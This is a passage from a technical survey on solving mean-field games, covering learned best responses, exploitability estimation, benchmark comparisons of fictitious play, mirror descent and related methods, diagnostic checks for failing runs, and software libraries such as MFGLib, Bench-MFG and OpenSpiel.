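p(x | t) = p₀(f⁻¹(x, t)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(x, t)/∂x|,

where p₀ is the density of the simple variable. The determinant accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes space near x. Within fictitious play, their algorithm trains a best response, then an averaged policy network, and finally the flow on trajectories from the averaged policy.

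They tested it on a beach bar game, a game where players stay near a target and the average position, and a game where players spread out over four rooms. In the beach bar game, exploitability fell about as much as in two simpler versions without the flow, and the distribution was smoother. In the four rooms game, sampling 5,000 trajectories was more than ten times faster. The main gains are thus a smoother mean field and faster sampling, rather than lower exploitability.

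The averaged policy is a weak point because the network outputs a single normal distribution over actions for each time and state. If half of the past responses moved one unit left and half one unit right, the best-fitting normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under that distribution, 38% of players move less than half a unit, although every past response moved a full unit. Games whose equilibrium mixes distant actions need a more flexible policy network.

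Their convergence theorem bounds exploitability in terms of the errors in the best response, the averaged policy and the density, but it is too strong as stated. If all three errors were zero, the bound would shrink like log k / k without a monotonicity condition, yet exact fictitious play cycles instead of converging in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs (1, 2). The same cycle appears if players choose points in a triangle whose corners are the three options. The theorem is more useful for identifying which errors to measure.

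### Learner or outer method?

When a run with networks stops improving, the cause may be the learner or the outer method. The most direct way to find out is to replace the learner with an exact solver on an instance small enough for tables. The benchmark of Magnino and colleagues lets users swap the best-response solver without changing the outer loop. They ran fictitious play on the beach bar game with exact best responses, with DQN and with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which adjusts a policy network directly and limits the size of each change. All three ended at a similar exploitability but differed along the way and in how much the runs varied. This preliminary comparison covers only one small monotone game, so it is not enough to rank the learners.

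If the exact version also cycles or stalls, more training won't help, and the remedy is a smaller step, averaging or another method. If only the learned version fails, the next step is to replace the response, the averaged policy and the mean field with their exact counterparts, one at a time and in that order. The loss ℓ against a fixed mean field directly measures the error in the response. To check the averaged policy, one can compare the mean field that the policy network produces with the average mean field of the past responses. The two should agree if transitions do not depend on the population.

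The small instance should keep the original horizon where possible. A shorter horizon can stabilise policy iteration, and it raises the largest step size at which mirror descent remains stable, so success on a short game doesn't rule out the outer method as the cause of failure on the original one. If no exact version is available, one can train each response ten times longer. If exploitability then plateaus at a lower level, the learner is probably the cause.

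### Exploitability is an estimate too

Computing exploitability requires the best possible deviation, which is the problem that the learner could only solve approximately. In practice, one trains a deviating player against the fixed mean field and reports how much more this player earns. Apart from sampling noise, this estimate is too low by the amount that the player's earnings fall below those of a best response. If everyone plays L in the congestion game, the true exploitability is 1, but the estimate would be 0 if the deviating player never tried R. A weak learner can therefore produce a bad policy and, when used to evaluate it, also give an exploitability near zero.

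Considering only deviations to policies from earlier rounds gives an estimate of exploitability with less computation. Wu and colleagues note that this estimate indicates progress but doesn't measure the distance from a true best response, and they use exact exploitability for their comparisons. The benchmark of Magnino and colleagues also needs the model to compute exploitability. Magnino, Shao and colleagues had only approximate values for their continuous games, which they list as a limitation.

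Exploitability computed with a learned mean field can be too high or too low. If returns change by at most L per unit of distance between mean fields, and the learned one is a distance d from the true one, the error has been proved to be at most 4Ld. This bound can be tightened to 2Ld, because the best return and the policy's own return each change by at most Ld.

Sampling noise matters once exploitability is small. If the return of a single game has a standard deviation of 5, estimating its mean to within a standard error of 0.01 takes 250,000 simulated games. Training several deviating policies for longer than the best responses inside the loop is worthwhile, with some of them starting from stored past responses. The program should then select the best one and measure its gain on fresh samples, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

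## Comparing the methods and judging a run

Published comparisons rank these methods differently. Perolat and colleagues concluded that mirror descent converges significantly faster than fictitious play. In the random games used by Magnino and colleagues, mirror descent is among the weakest methods, while fictitious play does well in almost all of them. Both results can be correct, because a ranking depends on the games, how the experimenters tuned each method and which policy they scored.

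### Random games

Bench-MFG, the benchmark of Magnino and colleagues, contains only stationary discounted games. Its solvers are given the model and do not learn from simulated play. For each hand-built game, they tried a grid of settings per method, ran each setting from four random seeds and kept the setting with the lowest average final exploitability. For most methods, the seed changes only the initial policy, so the spread over seeds measures how much the result depends on the starting point. Particle swarm optimisation also draws random numbers in every round, so its spread includes that randomness. The selection favours methods with more settings to try, such as mirror descent, which has a step size and a temperature, over fictitious play, which has nothing to tune.

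The benchmark also generates random games, called *MF-Garnets*. Each state-action pair gets a random base reward and random base probabilities of moving to a fixed number of next states. The mean field then changes both through random coefficients, either by adding a term that depends on the mean field (*additive* coupling) or by scaling the base value by such a term (*multiplicative* coupling). The theorems for monotone games do not apply, because nothing makes players avoid crowds and the transitions depend on the mean field.

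The table gives the mean and standard deviation of final exploitability over ten games per group. The small games have five actions and the larger ones have ten.

| Method | 5 states, additive transitions, multiplicative rewards | 5 states, both multiplicative | 25 states, both additive | 25 states, multiplicative transitions, additive rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.073 ± 0.219 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
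| Damped fixed-point iteration | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.040 ± 0.119 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 ± 3.59 | 0.041 ± 0.124 | 0.0030 ± 0.0046 | 0.0027 ± 0.0080 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 ± 4.87 | 0.322 ± 0.967 | 0.0010 ± 0.0026 | 0.0003 ± 0.0009 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 ± 1.86 | 0.744 ± 0.850 | 0.951 ± 0.288 | 0.932 ± 0.321 |
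| Online mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.010 ± 0.434 | 1.437 ± 0.394 | 1.473 ± 0.455 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.184 ± 0.245 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

For most methods the standard deviation of exploitability exceeds the mean. For ten nonnegative numbers, the standard deviation is at most three times the mean, and it reaches that limit only if nine of the numbers are zero. In the second group the ratio is 3.00 for fixed-point iteration, damped fixed-point iteration, policy iteration and smoothed policy iteration. Each of them solved nine games almost exactly and failed on one, where the exploitability was ten times the mean, or about 0.73 for fixed-point iteration and 3.2 for smoothed policy iteration. The order of these four methods in that group therefore depends on a single game.

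Fictitious play had no such failure there. Its ten exploitabilities add up to 0.12, so none exceeds that. It has the second-lowest mean in the first group, after particle swarm optimisation, and stays within a few thousandths of the best method on the larger games, although no theorem predicts this robustness.

Mirror descent and Boltzmann policy iteration fail differently. On the games with 25 states, their standard deviation is only about a third of the mean, so they fell short on most games, including ones that plain fixed-point iteration solved. Both use a softmax, and mirror descent's temperature after k rounds is 1/(ηk). If the step size η is too small for the number of rounds, the policy is still diffuse in every game. That would explain the pattern, and the result would then reflect the settings more than the method. Running the same games with a larger η would test this.

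Particle swarm optimisation searches over one number per state-action pair, or 25 numbers in the small games and 250 in the larger ones. It did best in the first group and worst in the last two. On the benchmark's four-room game, raising the number of particles from 50 to 800 only lowered its exploitability from 0.99 to 0.64.

Magnino and colleagues also tested random games with up to 400 states, using six actions, six possible next states and five seeds. With additive transitions and multiplicative rewards, fixed-point iteration, its damped version, fictitious play, policy iteration and smoothed policy iteration all had a mean exploitability below 0.02 at 400 states, while particle swarm optimisation had about 5.4. Fictitious play took 277 seconds, particle swarm optimisation about 422, and the other methods 175 to 181.

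The same type of game was much harder with five states, where fixed-point iteration averaged 1.65, probably because the interaction weakens as the game grows. The crowd's effect is a sum of independent random coefficients, weighted by the population shares. If the population spreads over S states, these coefficients largely cancel, and the sum is of order 1/√S, about 0.45 for five states and 0.05 for 400. A large random game is then close to an ordinary decision problem, so the scaling test is good evidence about computing time but weak evidence about how the methods perform under strong interaction in large games.

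### Crowds, mazes and an epidemic

Guo and Laurière compared eight configurations on two finite-horizon games with a logarithmic crowding penalty, the concert room (20 time steps) and a 7 × 7 maze (10 time steps). In the maze, everyone starts in one corner and heads for the opposite one. The *congestion weight* multiplies the crowding penalty. Every method started from the uniform policy and ran for 1,000 rounds. In half of the runs, each player made an extra random move with probability 0.5.

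| Game | Congestion weight | Random moves | Lowest final exploitability | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert room | 1 | No | Mirror descent, η = 0.1: 0.0077 | Fixed-point iteration oscillated |
| Concert room | 1 | Yes | Mirror descent, η = 0.1: 0.00075 | Fixed-point iteration oscillated |
| Maze | 1 | No | Mirror descent, η = 0.1: 0.045 | Fixed-point iteration stayed high |
| Maze | 1 | Yes | Mirror descent, η = 0.1: 0.000095 | Fixed-point iteration stayed high |
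| Concert room | 10 | No | Softmax fictitious play: 0.53 | Mirror descent, η = 0.01: 0.66 |
| Concert room | 10 | Yes | Fictitious play: 0.17 | Softmax fictitious play: 0.46; mirror descent, η = 0.01: 0.48 |

At weight 10, mirror descent with η = 0.1 still produced a highly exploitable policy. This fits the step-size threshold of the left-right congestion game, where a tenfold crowding penalty cuts the largest stable step from 4 to 0.4. If Guo and Laurière had tested only η = 0.1, mirror descent would have ranked best at one weight and among the worst at the other.

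Random moves made the maze far easier, lowering the final exploitability by a factor of almost 500. The survey by Laurière and colleagues has a similar result for a game where players spread out over four rooms. Fictitious play and mirror descent did best when movement was very noisy, and fictitious play fell behind when there was less noise. In the same survey, mirror descent and damped fixed-point iteration worked less well or failed when the step was too small or too large, and softmax fixed-point iteration failed at every temperature tested.

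Guo and Laurière's runs are a poor test of Boltzmann policy iteration, which ended with high exploitability. For this method, the runs used an inverse temperature of 0.1, which is a temperature of 10, while the other softmax methods had a temperature of 0.1.

Mirror descent can also fail where fixed-point iteration succeeds. In another game from the survey, two populations start in different rooms and want to swap rooms through two doors, and each dislikes meeting the other. Fixed-point iteration converged quickly, but mirror descent with η = 0.05 hardly made progress. Under its policy, both populations spread out in their own rooms instead of crossing. The game is not monotone. If the two populations move to opposite doors, each makes the other's new door more attractive, as in a coordination game.

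The survey also reports that fixed-point iteration converges quickly in a third game, in which four populations chase one another. But that passage repeats the description of the two-room game, including the doors, which the chasing game does not have, so it is safer to ignore the passage.

Guo and Laurière compared the methods on the epidemic game with horizons of 50 and 100 time steps. They chose the number of iterations for each method so that total running times were comparable, and divided exploitability by its value at the uniform start. At 50 steps, only MF-OMO with Adam brought this ratio below 1%. At 100 steps, MF-OMO with two other optimisers did too. Mirror descent, fictitious play and prior descent did not get below 1% at either horizon with any setting tested.

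### Why the rankings disagree

Tuning explains part of the disagreement. MFGLib's *Algorithms*, a page of the software's documentation, gives mirror descent a default step size of 1. On the 20-step rock-paper-scissors game, mirror descent cannot converge with a step above 0.2, which is probably why tuning helped when Guo and colleagues used this game as their example. Comparing methods at their default settings understates how well mirror descent performs, while using the best settings from a large search overstates it. A fairer comparison tunes each method with the same number of trials, on games other than those in the final comparison.

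The strength of the interaction matters as much. When the crowd hardly changes which action is best, as in large random games, fixed-point iteration finishes in a few rounds and smoothing only slows it down. When crowding is strong, smoothed methods do better than fixed-point iteration, because a method that returns a deterministic policy cannot find an equilibrium that mixes actions.

Experiments also differ in which policy they score. In Bench-MFG, damped fixed-point iteration returns its latest best response, and smoothed policy iteration returns its latest greedy policy. Guo and Laurière instead score the policy that matches the damped mean field. In the damped congestion game, this choice alone makes the difference between an exploitability of 1 and one of 0.03. Bench-MFG does average the policies of fictitious play, which may explain part of that method's advantage over damping there.

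In a stationary game, one policy may have several stationary mean fields. Bench-MFG assumes that each policy has only one, but this is false in the benchmark's epidemic game. If everyone goes out as much as possible, a healthy player catches the infection with probability 0.5m, where m is the infected share, and an infected player recovers with probability 0.1. The population is stationary when 0.5m(1 − m) = 0.1m, so m is either 0 or 0.8. Going out is optimal when nobody is infected, so the policy's exploitability is zero. But when 80% are infected, a player who cares enough about the future does better by staying at home. The policy's exploitability therefore depends on the distribution from which the program starts its forward sweeps. This cannot happen in a finite-horizon game, because the initial distribution is given.

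Comparing methods by number of rounds can mislead, because in a stationary game a round of fictitious play takes longer than a round of mirror descent. Comparing running times can also mislead if the methods reach different accuracy. On a small road network, Guo and Laurière timed 20 rounds of mirror descent at 0.076 seconds and 20 rounds of a standard solver for the corresponding game with 50 drivers at about 120 seconds, but they note that the two solvers did not reach the same accuracy. The most informative plot shows exploitability against running time, with every method run until it reaches the same target or clearly stops improving.

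### Judging a run

Two tests can check the code that computes exploitability before anyone relies on its results. The first uses the left-right game from MFGLib's *Quickstart*, which has a doubled penalty on the right and an equilibrium where two thirds of the players go left. Without discounting, the exploitability should be 0 for the equilibrium policy, 0.25 for the uniform policy, 1 for "always left" and 2 for "always right". The second test removes all crowd terms from the game of interest. This leaves an ordinary decision problem, which fixed-point iteration with exact best responses must solve in one round.

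The policy to score depends on the method. For fixed-point iteration, policy iteration and Boltzmann policy iteration, it is the latest policy. For fictitious play, damping and smoothed policy iteration, it is the policy that corresponds to the averaged mean field. For mirror descent, it makes sense to score both the latest policy and the occupancy-weighted average, because in cyclic games only the average may be good. In every case, the program should run the policy forward and measure exploitability against the resulting mean field.

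In their survey, Laurière and colleagues warn against stopping when successive mean fields are close. In round k of fictitious play, the average can change by at most 2/(k + 1), summed over all states and actions, even if the run never converges. Conversely, the mean field may settle while the best responses keep switching between tied actions. Only exploitability measures the distance from the equilibrium conditions.

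Doubling the number of rounds k helps tell a slow run from a stuck one. Exploitability halves if it falls like 1/k, and drops by about 29% if it falls like 1/√k, as for fictitious play in balanced rock-paper-scissors. If it stays the same, the run has reached a plateau.

Raw exploitability has to be compared with the size of the rewards. In the concert room, standing one cell lower raises the reward by about 2.7 per step. An exploitability of 0.0077 over the whole game is negligible next to that, while 0.53 is about a fifth of that one-step gain.

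Normalised exploitability can depend heavily on where the run starts. Suppose a run of the congestion game ends with 50.5% of the players on the left, which gives an exploitability of 0.005. That is 0.7% of the initial value if the run started with 90% on the left, and 50% if it started with 51%. MFGLib counts a game as solved when exploitability is at most an absolute tolerance plus a relative tolerance times the initial value. Because of the absolute tolerance, a game with very small rewards can count as solved before the first round. It is best to report the raw exploitability, its initial value and the typical size of a player's total reward.

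The uniform policy, fixed-point iteration and fictitious play with the weight 1/(k + 1) are useful baselines that take little compute. The uniform policy can do well if the aim is to spread out or if the equilibrium is symmetric, as in balanced rock-paper-scissors. Tuning a method is worthwhile only if the tuned method beats fictitious play.

**Seeds and starting points.** If a method computes exactly and draws no random numbers, running several seeds only helps if they give different initial policies. A learned best response adds sampling noise, so each starting point needs several seeds. When a study covers many games, one failure can dominate the mean number of rounds needed. MFGLib offers a *shifted geometric mean*, which adds a constant to each count, takes the geometric mean and subtracts the constant again. If two games need 10 and 20 rounds and a third is still unsolved at the limit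 of 500, the ordinary mean is 177, while the shifted geometric mean with a constant of 10 is 57. The shifted mean can hide the failure, so a study should also report the share of unsolved games.

Settings tuned for one game often do not suit another. The MFGLib documentation warns that even two versions of the same game may need very different settings, so a user who changes the horizon or the reward scale should tune again. It also warns that the library's automatic search may not try the default settings, so the tuned method can do worse than the untuned one.

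### From symptom to remedy

A run that fails usually shows one of a few patterns. The checks in the table take at most a few extra runs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability falls, then stays flat above zero | A fixed temperature or entropy bonus | Halve the temperature; the plateau should fall by about half | Lower the temperature in stages, or use exact fictitious play or mirror descent |
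| Exploitability hardly moves from the start | Steps or averaging weights are too small | Use ten times larger steps | Keep the largest step that does not oscillate |
| Flat only with a learned best response | Errors of the learner | Use an exact solver on a small version with the same horizon | Longer training or a better learner |
| Low and flat for a while, then rising | The run is leaving an unstable equilibrium | Move 1% of the mass to another action and continue | Let it run on, and record both equilibria |
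| Steady oscillation between the same few policies | Overreaction to the crowd | Halve the step size or damping weight; the oscillation should shrink or stop | Smaller steps or fictitious play; score the averaged policy |
| In fictitious play, each best response lasts longer than the one before | Cyclic payoffs | Divide the length of each run of one best response by that of the previous run | Ratio tends to 1: more rounds or mirror-prox. Ratio stays above 1: an entropy bonus or a moving reference policy |
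| Mirror descent circles ever further out | Cyclic payoffs, or too large a step | Halve the step size and score the average policy | Use the average if its exploitability falls; otherwise a moving reference policy |
| Low exploitability, different answers | Several equilibria | Compare mean fields, since policies may differ only in states nobody visits | Many starting points; choose the equilibrium that suits the purpose |
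| The averaged mean field looks right, but its policy is exploitable | Transitions depend on the crowd | Run the averaged policy forward and compare the two mean fields | Judge the policy only against the mean field it produces |

A symptom can have two causes at once. For example, softmax fictitious play on a cyclic game can show both a plateau and lengthening cycles. Changing one setting at a time, from the same starting point, separates their effects.

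A plateau in exploitability may also come from how the program implements the game. Bench-MFG rounds transition probabilities to a finite grid (multiples of 0.01 in its epidemic game). The rounded probabilities jump as the mean field changes, but the theorem that an equilibrium exists assumes they vary continuously. The rounded game may therefore have no exact equilibrium, and exploitability may stop falling at a small positive value with any method. A finer grid should lower that value.

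### Software

OpenSpiel is a general library for learning in games. Its *Available algorithms* lists fictitious play, mirror descent and its Munchausen version, fixed-point iteration, and Boltzmann policy iteration for mean-field games, and marks all five as lightly tested. Guo and colleagues report that the documentation describes the mean-field module as experimental. The survey and Guo and Laurière's crowd experiments both used OpenSpiel.

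MFGLib is a Python library, built on PyTorch, that focuses on finite-horizon mean-field games. The user supplies a reward function, a transition function, the horizon and the initial distribution. MFGLib currently provides fictitious play, mirror descent, prior descent, MF-OMO and a related method called occupation measure inclusion. Fictitious play with a constant weight of 1 gives fixed-point iteration. The solver returns the policies, exploitability and running time for every round, which most of the checks above require.

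Bench-MFG is the natural choice for stationary games and has the widest set of policy-iteration variants. It comes in plain Python and in JAX, a library that compiles numerical code for fast processors. CWibault's *MFAX*, also written in JAX, can compute the mean field exactly or from sampled trajectories. Comparing the two on the same game shows how much of the remaining exploitability comes from sampling the population.
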